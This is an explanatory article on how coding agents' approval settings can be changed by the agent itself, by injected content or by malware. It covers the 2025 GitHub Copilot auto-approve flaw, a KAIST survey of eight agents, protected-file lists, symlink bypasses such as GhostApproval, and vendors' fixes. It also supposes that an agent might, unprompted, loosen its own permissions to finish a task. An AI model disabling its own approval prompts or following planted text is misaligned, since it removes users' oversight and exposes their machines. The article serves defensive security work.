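# Protecting an AI agent's approval settings from changes by the agent or by injected content

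## Approval settings in AI agents and who can change them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or fetching web pages. Coding agents do this on a software developer's own computer, where a wrong command can delete a folder or send a password to a stranger. Most coding agents therefore ask a person for consent before taking risky actions. An *approval setting* is a stored value that determines which actions need this consent. Because frequent requests slow the work, many products also offer an *auto-approve mode*, which some call "YOLO" or "bypass" mode, in which the agent acts without asking.

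An agent's approval setting is often a line in a text file, and coding agents routinely edit files. An agent that can edit that line can turn off its own approval prompts. It may do so because an outsider has planted text that steers it, or unprompted, in the course of a task. GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, had a flaw of this kind in 2025, and other products had similar flaws. Other software on the machine can also change the setting.

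### From a tool call to a prompt

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or start a program by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, lists the idea that the model executes tools directly as a common misunderstanding. The approval check takes place before the harness runs the tool, when it can still hold the request back.

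The VS Code documentation page *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three permission levels for Microsoft's code editor, one of which applies to each chat session. If the agent asks to run a terminal command that deletes an old build folder, the harness runs it at once under "Allow all". Under "Assisted permissions", a language model assesses the command, and the user sees a question only if the model does not approve it. Under "Manual permissions", the default, the harness checks the command against the user's approval settings and asks the user about anything they do not allow.

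For terminal commands, those settings are a list of patterns, each marked true or false. VS Code splits a compound command into its parts and runs the whole line without asking only if every part matches a true pattern and none matches a false one. By default, common read-only commands run without approval, while deletion commands require it. The user can still approve a command that matches a false pattern. In sessions on the Copilot harness, however, the runtime can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it evaluates the list, so these can run without asking even if they match a false pattern.

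When an approval prompt appears, the user can allow the action once, for the session or always. If the user chooses "Always Allow" for a terminal command on their own machine, VS Code adds the command to the list of patterns in the user's settings, and the permission survives a restart. Users therefore change approval settings in ordinary use by clicking in a dialog. The product needs a legitimate way to write these changes, and the security problem is ensuring that only the user can make them.

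VS Code also has a global setting that approves tools in every project the user opens, and a typed command that does the same for a single session. A mode named Autopilot approves all tools, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise stop the work. VS Code shows a warning and asks for confirmation the first time a user selects Allow all or Autopilot or turns on the global setting.

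A *sandbox* is separate from approval settings. It uses the operating system to limit which files and networks a process can reach. In VS Code, it restricts terminal commands even when the agent runs them without asking for approval, but it does not cover every tool. The VS Code documentation describes terminal auto-approval as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox or a container where prompt injection is a concern.

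These checks don't depend on who wrote the stored value, so a pattern that an attacker added would approve commands just as one that the user added would. Products differ in how soon a change takes effect. IBM's *Approval settings*, which documents the command-line agent Bob Shell, states that edits to Bob Shell's settings file take effect when the user next starts a session. If a harness applies changes immediately, an agent can alter the setting in one step and act under the new value in the next, leaving the user no time to notice.

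### Project, user and managed settings

A coding agent works in a *workspace*, the project folder whose files it can normally edit. Products keep settings in up to three places, some closer to that folder than others.

| Place | Example | Who can ordinarily write there |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings, stored with the project | The settings files in a project's `.claude` folder, for Anthropic's Claude Code | Anyone who contributes to the project, and the agent unless the product guards the file |
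| User settings, stored in the user's own account | The Bob Shell settings file in the user's home folder, for IBM | The user, and programs that run with the user's rights |
| Managed settings, imposed by an administrator | An organisation's policy on permission levels, for VS Code | The administrator |

Project settings are stored with the code, so a team can share them, but this also puts them where the agent can edit most freely. Anthropic says that in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, file edits inside the project directory are not checked by the classifier, the model that screens riskier actions. Its reasons are that routine coding should not wait for the classifier and that people can review the edits through version control, which records every change to a project. These reasons hold for source code, which usually does harm only when someone runs it, but they are weaker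 for approval settings, because a loosened setting can take effect before anyone reviews the change. A product that keeps approval settings in the workspace therefore has to make that file an exception to the agent's general permission to edit.

User settings are stored outside the workspace, so a file-editing tool confined to the project can't change them. An agent with a command line still can, because the programs it starts normally run with the user's own rights. By default, VS Code requires approval for a terminal command when it detects that the command writes outside the workspace, but it labels this feature experimental and warns that the detection is limited. Moving a setting from the project to the user's account therefore reduces the agent's access to it, but blocks that access completely only if something else, such as a sandbox, also restricts the agent's programs.

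An organisation's administrators can disable some of VS Code's permission levels, force manual approval for particular tools, and require sandboxing so that users cannot turn it off. A managed default only sets the level at which new sessions start, and users can still switch to any other level the organisation allows.

Products can also restrict which settings take effect from each source. Anthropic's reference page for Claude Code lists the permitted scope of every setting. Claude Code ignores the setting that arranges the model menu when it appears in a project file, so a copied project cannot relabel the user's menu. It accepts some other settings only from an administrator. If several files cap how much reasoning a model may do, Claude Code applies the lowest cap, so a project file can lower the limit but not raise it. For the setting that reports prices, it ignores a part of the Windows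 registry because the user can write to it. These examples concern models and billing, but the same rules suit approval settings. VS Code has a similar restriction for approvals. It applies terminal and web-address rules from the user's settings to the local host process for agent sessions but does not copy workspace settings there.

### Three authors of an unwanted change

*Prompt injection* is text planted in material the agent reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of files or web pages as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security study from the South Korean university KAIST, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker adds instructions to the user's input or the system's standing instructions, from indirect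 injection, where the instructions are in outside content such as a web page or document.

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only write or rename files in a project that a developer later opens, and who cannot alter the agent's system instructions directly or intercept network traffic. The attacker may plant text in an instruction file meant for agents, in the documentation or in the source code. The developer then gives the agent an ordinary task that leads it to read many files. *Workspace Topology* counts instruction files as a channel for indirect injection, but Lee and colleagues class them as direct because the harness inserts their contents into the requests it sends to the model.

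Lee and colleagues find that each model-level defence is incomplete. Developers can train a model to separate instructions from data, but this works only with specially tuned models and gives no protection when the planted text is in an instruction file, because the agent is supposed to obey such files. Filters that rely on fixed patterns miss new wording, and carefully made inputs can deceive filters that use a language model. The approval prompt is a second line of defence when the model has already followed the wrong instruction. If the same instruction can also change the approval setting, both defences fail.

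A similar objection applies when a model makes the approval decision. Three of the eight agents in the KAIST study offered approval by a language model, and one used it by default. In that agent, a value in the model's own tool call determined whether the harness asked the user, so text that influenced the model could also influence the approval decision without changing the stored setting. VS Code's Assisted level instead has a judge assess each tool call, though the judge can make mistakes, according to the documentation.

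The agent may also change its approval settings on its own initiative, without injected instructions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for shell commands, uses a threat model in which the user's request is harmless but the agent may make mistakes or go beyond what the user intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of file misuse across 13 agent frameworks and describes agents that regularly corrupt data, delete files and leak secrets without an attacker. Those reports concern files and are not evidence that agents have loosened their own permissions. The risk is still worth planning for because, as the same study observes, frequent permission prompts block agents, and an agent that can edit the setting could remove the block to continue its task.

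*Shall We Approve?* also assumes that the approver is trustworthy and that every proposed shell command must be approved before its effects become permanent. These assumptions are reasonable for a study of how to approve well, but an approval setting that the agent can change undermines them, because the agent can then remove the approver from the process.

Other software on the machine is the third possible source of changes to approval settings. Tenable, a security company, describes malware that edits the settings files of AI coding assistants. This malware already runs on the computer and edits the files without going through a model, so better resistance to prompt injection does not protect against it. A rule that binds only the agent's file-editing tool does not protect against it either. In practice, other software is not always separate from the agent, because an agent often starts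 other programs itself. *Shall We Approve?* notes that scripts, build files and compiled programs in a workspace may do more than their names suggest. A user who approves a test run may in effect approve whatever the test script writes, including a new approval setting. An agent's *writable scope*, everything it can change without a fresh human decision, therefore has to include what it can change through programs it starts.

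### The KAIST survey of eight coding agents

Lee and colleagues examined how eight widely used coding agents handled approval settings and who could change them in 2025. Four were VS Code extensions, and four were applications or parts of their vendors' own editors. The researchers were still reporting flaws to the vendors, so they withheld the products' names and called the agents A1 to A8.

The team first listed each agent's tools and the ways outside text could reach its model. It then placed a proxy between the agent and the model to record their messages, ran test prompts chosen to trigger particular tools, and watched for changes in the workspace's configuration files. Finally, it read the source code where it was public and reverse-engineered other agents. Two products ran part of their program on the vendor's servers, so the team had to rely on observed behaviour for those parts.

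All eight agents had at least one channel for indirect prompt injection and let users turn approval off. Six asked the user by default before running terminal commands, one left the decision to a language model, and one shipped with approval disabled. The team found 15 security issues across the eight agents. By combining them, it ran arbitrary commands in five agents and stole data from across the user's system in four, all without the user's approval.

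The study describes two agents, A1 and A2, that could overwrite their own configuration files without asking. A1 stored its approval switch, which turned the whole approval mechanism on or off, in a workspace file. Since A1 could edit workspace files, including this one, without approval, it could turn off its own supervision, even for terminal commands. A2 stored the configuration of its *MCP servers*, helper programs that give an agent extra tools, in the workspace. That configuration file names the command that starts each server, so an agent that can rewrite it can have a command run without changing the approval setting. Protecting only the approval switch would therefore have fixed A1 but not A2.

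In both cases someone else had already reported the problem to the vendor, which suggests that the weakness was not hard to find. Vendors also said that some of the behaviour the team reported was intended, and declined to change it. Lee and colleagues attribute these refusals largely to the fact that the user triggers the attack by asking the agent to read the poisoned material. They respond that developers search the web and copy projects every day. Because the products have changed since the study appeared in September 2025, and the study omits their names and version numbers, its counts cannot show which current releases are safe.

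## The 2025 GitHub Copilot settings-file flaw

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent could turn off its own approval prompts in VS Code by editing a settings file in the project it was working on. Text planted in that project, or in a web page the agent read, could cause it to do this. Microsoft published the flaw on 12 August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773, its number in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Agent A1 in the KAIST study, whose product name was withheld, had much the same weakness. GitHub, Microsoft and a researcher who reported the Copilot flaw each published an account of it. Together, these accounts show which design decisions produced the flaw and which of them the fixes reversed.

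### Four conditions that held together

The flaw depended on four conditions:

- A file in the workspace could hold the switch that approved all tools.
- The agent could edit that file without asking.
- The edit reached the disk before the user reviewed it.
- The editor applied the new value at once.

VS Code accepted an approval setting named `chat.tools.autoApprove` in the `settings.json` file of a project's `.vscode` folder, alongside harmless preferences such as indentation width. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the disclosure by security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that with this setting on, Copilot ran terminal commands and browsed the web without confirmation on Windows, macOS and Linux. Microsoft labelled the setting experimental but included it in the ordinary edition of VS Code, so developers who had never heard of it or signed up for experimental features were also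 exposed.

The second condition was that VS Code decided whether to ask for confirmation based on which tool the agent called, regardless of which file it changed. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which The Stack attributes to the GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, explains that each tool could have its own confirmation step. The tool that installs editor extensions always asked, as did tools from MCP servers. Some standard tools, such as the one that reads files, ran without asking because constant prompts would be tedious. The file-editing tool also wrote to the workspace without asking, so the agent could change the approval setting, or create the settings file if the project had none, without the user's confirmation.

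The editing tool saves each edit immediately by design. According to GitHub, this helps the agent work through changes to several files step by step. Programs that the agent starts, such as a test run, read files from the disk, so they would miss edits that were only proposed on screen.

VS Code also reloaded the settings file and the MCP server configuration file after every change. This let users see the effect of a new preference immediately, but it meant that the agent's next tool call ran under the new value. In Bob Shell, the same edit would not have taken effect until the next session.

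Removing any one of these conditions would have blocked this route to the approval switch, but some fixes would have left other files exposed. Embrace The Red points out that the agent could also add MCP servers and write to `tasks.json`, which defines commands the editor can run for a project. Developers often use several agents in one project, and the other agents' configuration files are commonly in the same folder. If Microsoft had only moved the approval switch out of the workspace, the agent could still have edited all of these files without asking. A check on each edit can protect them too, provided it recognises them.

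Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp had the same kind of flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Amp could add commands to its own list of pre-approved commands, even though that list was in the user's settings and not in the project. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw that summer, within days of it being reported.

### Why "keep or undo" was not an approval

VS Code showed the user every edit the agent made, with "keep" and "undo" buttons. These appeared after the harness had already run the tool, so they were not a request for consent, though they looked like one. GitHub explains that the file had already changed on disk, so pressing "keep" did nothing. Pressing "undo" restored the old text but could not reverse what the agent had done while the new value was in force.

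In Stepankin's test, his agent read a GitHub issue (a bug report or request filed with a project) that contained planted instructions. The agent then changed the user's settings file so that VS Code would start a different program in place of one of the user's MCP servers. VS Code immediately reloaded the configuration and started the program, a harmless calculator, before Stepankin could respond or review the change.

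This test changed a file outside the project and did not touch the approval switch. It relied on the other three conditions: the agent edited without asking, the edit reached the disk before review, and the editor applied it immediately. Keeping the setting in the user's account did not protect it, because the agent's editing tool could reach that file too.

GitHub considers this kind of attack easier to notice than two other flaws from the same assessment, in which the agent sent private data to an outside website without editing anything. An attentive user might notice an unexpected change to a settings file and undo it, which can limit the damage if the switch would otherwise stay on for weeks. But this chance to undo the change is not an approval step, because the agent continues without waiting for the user's answer.

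Reviewing a change to an approval setting after it is written could work only if the editor didn't apply the new value until the user pressed "keep". Otherwise, the editor has to ask before writing. Embrace The Red says a person should ideally approve every modification first, and notes that many other editors show the proposed change and wait for the developer's decision. That would have stopped both the attack on the approval switch and Stepankin's attack, but the user would have had to answer a prompt for each edit in a task that may involve dozens. Microsoft later chose to ask only about certain files.

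### Who reported the flaw and how Microsoft rated it

Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft confirmed that it could reproduce it. A few weeks later, Microsoft told him that it was already tracking the issue and would have a patch by August. GitHub names Rehberger and Markus Vervier, of Persistent Security, as outside researchers who had reported the same underlying problem with immediate file changes. Stepankin found his variant independently while assessing Copilot for GitHub. His test material is dated late May 2025, about a month before Rehberger's report.

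The CVE record, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10, because the attack is simple to carry out, needs no existing rights on the victim's machine and can seriously compromise data and the computer's operation. The score would have been higher if the attack had not needed the user's participation. Microsoft's advisory of the same title explains that a user has to trigger the planted content in the application. Lee and colleagues found that vendors sometimes declined reports because an attack needed the user's participation, but Microsoft treated this as one factor in the score and fixed the flaw.

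The advisory also credits a third outside researcher, Ari Marzuk. Its title calls the flaw "remote", although the score classes the attack as local. Microsoft explains that "remote" refers to the attacker's location, while the code runs on the victim's own computer.

Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that build a command from outside input without making special characters in it harmless. The category fits poorly because the attack on the approval switch did not depend on special characters. The agent wrote a valid setting into a file it was free to edit, and there was no limit on who could change that setting. The CVE record does not show that an approval setting was involved, but Microsoft's *Visual Studio release notes* describe a vulnerability in which "Copilot changes settings to set chat.tools.autoApprove to true".

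When Microsoft published the advisory, it knew of no attacks that used the flaw and considered exploitation less likely. The next day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added an assessment to the CVE record that also listed no exploitation but rated the potential technical impact as total. The evidence that the flaw was serious is strong, since researchers repeatedly demonstrated it and Microsoft confirmed it. There is no comparable evidence that it harmed anyone outside a test.

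### Separate fixes for Visual Studio and VS Code

Copilot works in both Visual Studio, a large development environment, and VS Code, a lighter editor. They are separate Microsoft products with their own version numbers and updates. Microsoft's record for CVE-2025-53773 lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Microsoft released 17.14.12, which contains the fix, on 12 August 2025. The release notes describe the unwanted change to the approval switch but not how the update prevents it, so it is unclear from them which of the four conditions Microsoft removed in Visual Studio.

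Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code. Embrace The Red reports that Microsoft's August security release fixed it, but doesn't distinguish between the two products. For VS Code, however, GitHub describes one protection already in place and another still to come.

The existing protection stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace. This blocked the route Stepankin had used, because his test changed the user's settings file. It did not protect the approval switch in the project's own `.vscode` folder, which is inside the workspace.

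At that point, only VS Code Insiders, the preview edition, required confirmation before edits to sensitive files, including configuration files. Microsoft added this protection to the standard edition in version 1.104, on 11 September 2025, thirty days after it published the CVE record. Neither that record nor GitHub's account mentions an earlier VS Code release that stopped unapproved edits to the project's settings file.

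The record for CVE-2025-53773 lists affected versions of Visual Studio but not of VS Code, the product in which researchers publicly demonstrated the flaw. An administrator who searches for the listed versions to decide which computers need an update would find outdated copies of Visual Studio but miss those of VS Code.

Version 1.104 also fixed a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-55319, which is easy to confuse with the August one. Microsoft's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits three different people for it: Tarek Nakkouch, Ruben Gutierrez and Talon Uptain. Its severity score is 8.8, and its basic ratings match those of the August flaw except that Microsoft classed this attack as coming over a network and the August one as local. The CVE entry, also from Microsoft, describes the flaw only as AI command injection that lets an attacker run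 code. Neither document states which setting or file was involved, or which change in 1.104 fixed the flaw. The shared release date does not show that CVE-2025-55319 is the VS Code counterpart of the Copilot settings flaw.

### The changes in VS Code 1.104

The most important change for this flaw was that, from version 1.104 on, the agent asks for confirmation by default before it edits common system folders, files outside the workspace, or dotfiles. A dotfile's name begins with a dot, which by convention marks it as configuration. Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) explains that an agent might accidentally or maliciously change important files, such as configuration files, with immediate effects on the user's machine. The name `settings.json` does not begin with a dot, but its folder's name does, and GitHub had described the coming check as one for configuration files.

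The confirmation removes two of the four conditions for the files it covers. The agent can no longer edit these files without approval, and the user sees the change before it is written to disk. They are now protected files, and whether VS Code asks for confirmation depends on the file as well as the tool. The agent can still edit ordinary source files without confirmation, so it can work at nearly its former speed.

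Users can choose which files need confirmation by listing file patterns in a setting named `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove`. This list is itself an approval setting, and an agent that could change it freely could exempt any file from confirmation. The list's safety therefore depends on how well the file that stores it is protected. GitHub (2025), announcing the release a day later, called the confirmation "an additional layer of safety". That modest description fits, because researchers later found gaps in the check.

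Microsoft also renamed the approval switch from `chat.tools.autoApprove` to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and did not carry over existing values, so everyone who had turned it on, intentionally or by accident, had to turn it on again. The rename also cancelled any value that an agent or an attacker had already set under the old name, although Microsoft does not give this as a reason.

The third change was a warning that VS Code shows the first time it is about to use the switch. Microsoft calls the message "deservedly scary-looking", and it lets the user back out and disable the setting. Because the warning depends on first use, it should also appear when someone other than the user has written the value into a file. This weakens the fourth condition, since the new value then needs a human decision to take effect. A user who has already accepted the warning does not get this protection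 again.

Microsoft says it renamed the switch and added the warning because it had seen people turn the switch on "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some users had also believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically, which was never true. The new name makes it clearer that the switch applies to all tools. In the same release, Microsoft required users to opt in explicitly before automatic approval of terminal commands took effect. These changes were meant to ensure that users who turn off the prompts do so knowingly. They help prevent mistakes, but Microsoft did not present them as a fix for agents that edit their own settings.

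The table compares the VS Code changes by the condition each one affects.

| Change in VS Code | Condition it affects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No agent edits outside the workspace (before 1.104) | Unasked edits, for files in the user's account | The project's settings file, which is inside the workspace |
| Confirmation before edits to certain files (1.104) | Unasked edits and writing before review, for the files covered | Any sensitive file that the patterns miss |
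| New name for the switch, with no migration (1.104) | None directly, but it cancels values stored under the old name | New values stored under the new name |
| Warning at first use (1.104) | Immediate effect of a new value, until the user accepts the warning | Later changes, once the user has accepted |

None of these changes clearly removes the first condition, that a workspace file could hold the switch. Microsoft describes a new name for the setting but does not state whether a workspace file could still contain it. If it could, protecting the switch in 1.104 depended on the confirmation and the warning, which work only if the user reads them and refuses a change they did not ask for.

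GitHub also recommended precautions that do not depend on the approval switch. Opening an unfamiliar project in VS Code's restricted mode disables the Copilot chat extension, so there is no agent to mislead. This does not help if the planted text arrives after the user has marked the project as trusted, for example in a GitHub issue. Running VS Code's tools in a container or on a cloud machine means the commands run in an isolated environment instead of directly on the developer's computer, though the four conditions remain.

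The switch still exists. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* lists it as off by default, with a note that it "disables critical security protections". Administrators can turn it off so that users cannot turn it back on, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*. By default, VS Code also still starts new or outdated MCP servers automatically when it detects a change to their configuration, a feature that Microsoft labels experimental. GitHub lists a separate safeguard for this case. The configuration can still change immediately, but the user must accept a dialog to trust an MCP server before VS Code starts it.

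## Asking before edits to protected files

VS Code 1.104 lets the agent edit ordinary source files freely but makes it ask before it changes certain others. Roo Code, Claude Code and several other coding agents have a similar check. Each has a list of *protected files*, which the agent may not edit at all or may edit only after a person confirms. In outline, the check runs before every edit as follows:

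1. Take the path that the agent gave in its tool call.
2. Resolve the path to the real file on the disk, since one file can have several paths.
3. Compare the real file with the list of protected files.
4. If it matches, show the user the real file and the proposed change, and write only if the user agrees. If it does not match, write without asking.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent tries to add a line to `settings.json` in the project's `.vscode` folder. The harness works out which file the path leads to, finds the folder on the protected list, and holds the edit until the user answers. When the agent edits the test itself, the edit goes ahead because the file doesn't match anything on the list.

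This design leaves approval settings where they are, so a vendor can add it without moving anyone's files. But the agent's editing tool can still reach those files, and only the check prevents unapproved edits, so an error at any step lets one through.

### Files missing from the list

Roo Code, an agent that works inside the user's code editor, had to extend its protection several times in 2025. Users can let it write files without asking, an option that is off by default, and those who turned it on depended on the list of protected files.

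Roo Code first protected its own configuration files. Tenable's *CVE-2025-53098* describes how an attacker who influenced the agent's prompts could make it write a command into the MCP configuration file, much as with agent A2 in the KAIST study. From version 3.20.3, users must turn on a second, separate option before Roo Code can write to any file in the `.roo/` folder without asking.

VS Code, the editor Roo Code runs in, also reads configuration from the project. In an advisory of 7 July 2025, Roo Code (2025) reported that an agent allowed to write files without approval could change VS Code's settings files and so cause the editor to run an attacker's code. The advisory's example is the setting that names the program VS Code uses to check PHP code, which is not an approval setting, and the advisory mentions that there were other ways to the same result. Version 3.22.6 added the whole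 `.vscode/` folder to the list of protected files, so Roo Code did not have to identify every dangerous setting in it.

VS Code can also store settings and tasks in a `.code-workspace` file, which can be outside the `.vscode` folder. Roo Code's *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace* (2025), published on 4 September, reports that these files lacked the folder's protection. An agent could write tasks into one of them, and the editor could run those tasks when the user reopened the workspace. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-58372*, lists 3.25.23 as the last affected version. Roo Code fixed the vulnerability in 3.26.0.

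Users may find it hard to tell which files the list now covers. Roo Code names only the `.roo/` folder and the `.rooignore` file as protected in its documentation on automatic approval, although its advisories also cover VS Code's configuration. The same page describes an "Include protected files" option that lifts the protection. This option is also an approval setting, so it needs the same care as the setting it overrides.

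To make a complete list of protected files, a vendor has to know every file from which any program on the machine takes commands, including programs written by other companies. The code editor Cursor had a gap for Git, a widely used version-control program. According to the security company Intruder, before Cursor 2.5 an agent under prompt injection could write to a project's Git settings, including hooks, which are commands that Git runs automatically at certain points. The flaw scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and the attack needed no action from the user because Git would run the commands by itself.

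A longer list catches more of these files but interrupts the user more often. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, which documents the data company's agent, gives a fairly long default list. It covers the JSON files in `.vscode` folders, everything under `.git`, `.code-workspace` files, the `.env` file where projects often keep passwords, and build files for several programming languages. It also covers `package.json`, which JavaScript developers change whenever they add a library. A user who must confirm such routine edits many times a day may stop reading the prompts or turn them off.

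The order in which a product applies its patterns also matters. In Snowflake's agent, the last matching pattern takes precedence, so adding a broad pattern at the end to approve edits throughout a folder may cancel the protection of sensitive files in it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code looks first for a rule that denies the action, then for one that requires asking the user, and only then for one that allows it. A broad rule that requires asking therefore still applies when a narrower rule would allow the edit. This makes exceptions harder to write, but users are less likely to remove a protection by accident.

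### Writes that the check did not cover

Even a complete list fails if some of the agent's tools can write to files without checking it. On 11 November 2025, two months after adding the confirmation to VS Code, Microsoft published two advisories with the same title for Copilot Chat, the extension that supplied the agent. According to both, an agent under prompt injection in version 0.32.4 and earlier could bypass the confirmation and edit sensitive files, including the project's `.vscode/settings.json`.

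Microsoft's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) explains that the fix for the first flaw, CVE-2025-62222, guards newly created files in the same way as changes to existing ones. Evidently the check had not covered new files, so the agent could add a settings file to a project that had none, as in the original Copilot flaw.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-62449, concerned the paths that the agent passed to its editing tools. Microsoft's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) reports that the fix validates those paths, but the report does not describe which ones had bypassed the guard. In general, a check that compares only the text of a path can miss a match, because a program can name the same file by its full path from the top of the disk or by a shorter path from the current folder.

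Microsoft rated the first flaw high and the second moderate, although it described their effects in identical words. The second advisory lists the repaired version as 0.32.0 in one place and 0.32.5 in another. The separate security record from Microsoft (2025) lists 0.32.5, which also repairs the first flaw. Both advisories recommended that users who could not update keep untrusted material away from the agent, which is difficult in ordinary coding work.

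Claude Code's rules have had similar gaps between tools. A rule that forbids reading a file also stops the Edit tool and, since version 2.1.228, the Write tool from changing the file or creating one in its place. The rule still does not cover the tool that edits notebooks, which are documents that mix text and runnable code, so Anthropic recommends a rule against editing for any file that no tool should change. That rule has to name the Edit tool. Claude Code accepts a rule that names the Write tool and a path but never applies it, because it checks paths only against rules for Edit or Read. A user with such a rule could wrongly believe that it protected the file.

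### Symbolic links and GhostApproval

A symbolic link, or symlink, is an entry in a folder that points to another file. Writing to the link normally changes the file it points to, which may be in a different folder. Developers use links for ordinary purposes, and a copied project can contain them. If a harness checks only the link's own name, it can miss an edit to a protected file.

Roo Code had a flaw of this type in 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-58373* (2025), a record in a database of open-source software flaws, describes how a link could bypass `.rooignore`, the file where users list what the agent may not read. The flaw exposed file contents but did not let the agent change them.

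*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, showed that a link in a malicious project could also redirect an agent's writes to a file outside the workspace. This worked in all six coding assistants the paper covers. Most of Wiz's examples concern files that control logins or run when the user opens a terminal. But in one test, the link led to Claude Code's own settings file, so the same weakness can expose approval settings.

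The products differed in what they showed the user and when. The table gives each vendor's response as Wiz reported it at publication.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer, from AWS | An undo button, after the write | AWS fixed it in language server 1.69.0 |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | A question that named the link | Anthropic rejected the report, but current versions resolve links and warn |
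| Cursor | The proposed change, under the link's name | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0 |
| Antigravity, from Google | A question that named the link | Google fixed it on 22 May |
| Augment | Nothing | Augment acknowledged the report and promised an update |
| Windsurf, from Cognition | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Cognition acknowledged the report |

In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the user could refuse the edit before it happened but was not shown the file's accurate name. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote to the disk before the user decided, which is the same weakness as Copilot's "keep or undo" buttons. Resolving the link would not be enough in such a product if it still asked the user after writing. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the Amazon Q flaw as missing validation of links that lead outside the workspace. The bulletin does not state whether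 the fix also moved the user's decision ahead of the write. It lists updated versions of the Amazon Q plug-ins for four families of code editor, because all the plug-ins contained the faulty component.

In several tests, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the file behind the link, but the user didn't see this because the approval prompt showed only the path from the tool call. The harness has to resolve the path and display the result, since a better model would not have fixed the prompt.

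The harness also needs a safe response when it cannot resolve a path, as Cursor's flaw shows. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Cursor resolved each path to check that it stayed inside the workspace, but if resolution failed, it used the original path and wrote without approval. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), the official record, adds that an agent could use this flaw to replace the helper program for Cursor's sandbox, and later commands would then run without the sandbox's limits.

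The official record describes a write with no approval, while Wiz describes one the user approved under a misleading name. The two accounts may cover different routes to the same file. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that Cursor credited both Wiz and Cato AI Labs with the discovery. It also reports that the security company Adversa AI had published the same pattern in May, under the name SymJack, after testing six agents, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. These overlapping discoveries make an isolated programming error unlikely. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack.

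Google, AWS and Cursor each fixed the problem about three months after Wiz reported it to them. Cognition received Wiz's report on 2 March and acknowledged it on 23 June. At publication, Wiz listed the fixes for Augment and Windsurf as in progress but had heard nothing further from either company.

### Whether the user consented

Anthropic did not accept that Claude Code had a vulnerability. Wiz sent its report on 14 February 2026, and Anthropic replied the next day that the case fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to guard against. Anthropic argued that the user had made two decisions. Before a session starts, the user must confirm that they trust the folder. This is a form of *workspace trust*, a one-time declaration that a project folder may load its own configuration. The user then approved the edit when Claude Code asked. In Anthropic's view, Claude Code was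 therefore carrying out the user's decision, even if the folder was malicious.

That boundary is defensible. A person who trusts a malicious project will often run its tests or build scripts, which can do harm without any link, so protection against deceptive links does little for that person. Accurate descriptions of a coding agent's edits can't make a malicious project safe to run.

Wiz answers that consent has to be informed. If the prompt names a project settings file but the write goes to a file that controls logins, the user has approved a different change from the one being made. Wiz calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty". It does not claim to settle the wider question of design philosophy, which is whether a tool should protect people from deceptive projects or leave them to recognise the deception.

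Wiz has the better argument about the prompt itself. The user agreed to trust a folder and to edit the file named in the prompt, but the write went through a link to a different file outside that folder, so neither decision covered it. Users also trust a folder only once, and other contributors can add a link to the project later. A user who trusts a folder but keeps the prompts on presumably wants a chance to catch what the first decision missed. Anthropic's argument would be much stronger if the user had seen the real destination and agreed anyway.

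Three of the six vendors had released fixes and two had only acknowledged the report, although Wiz also says that most vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it.

Anthropic and Wiz disagree less in practice than they do formally, because Claude Code now resolves links and warns before writing to sensitive files. Wiz found this behavior in versions from 2.1.173 on. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had added the warning after an internal review, in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists its finding against version 2.1.42, which is newer. If both accounts are correct, the warning existed but did not appear in the case Wiz tested. Neither company explains the difference.

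### How Claude Code now handles links

When a user approves a terminal command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the new rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, normally at the top of the project's repository. An agent that could edit this file freely could grant itself the same permission, so Claude Code treats the `.claude` folder as protected, along with `.git`. Anthropic states that Claude Code never approves writes to protected paths automatically, except in its bypass mode and some planning sessions.

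When a path goes through a link, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. An attacker therefore cannot use a link to gain access if either the path or the file is forbidden.

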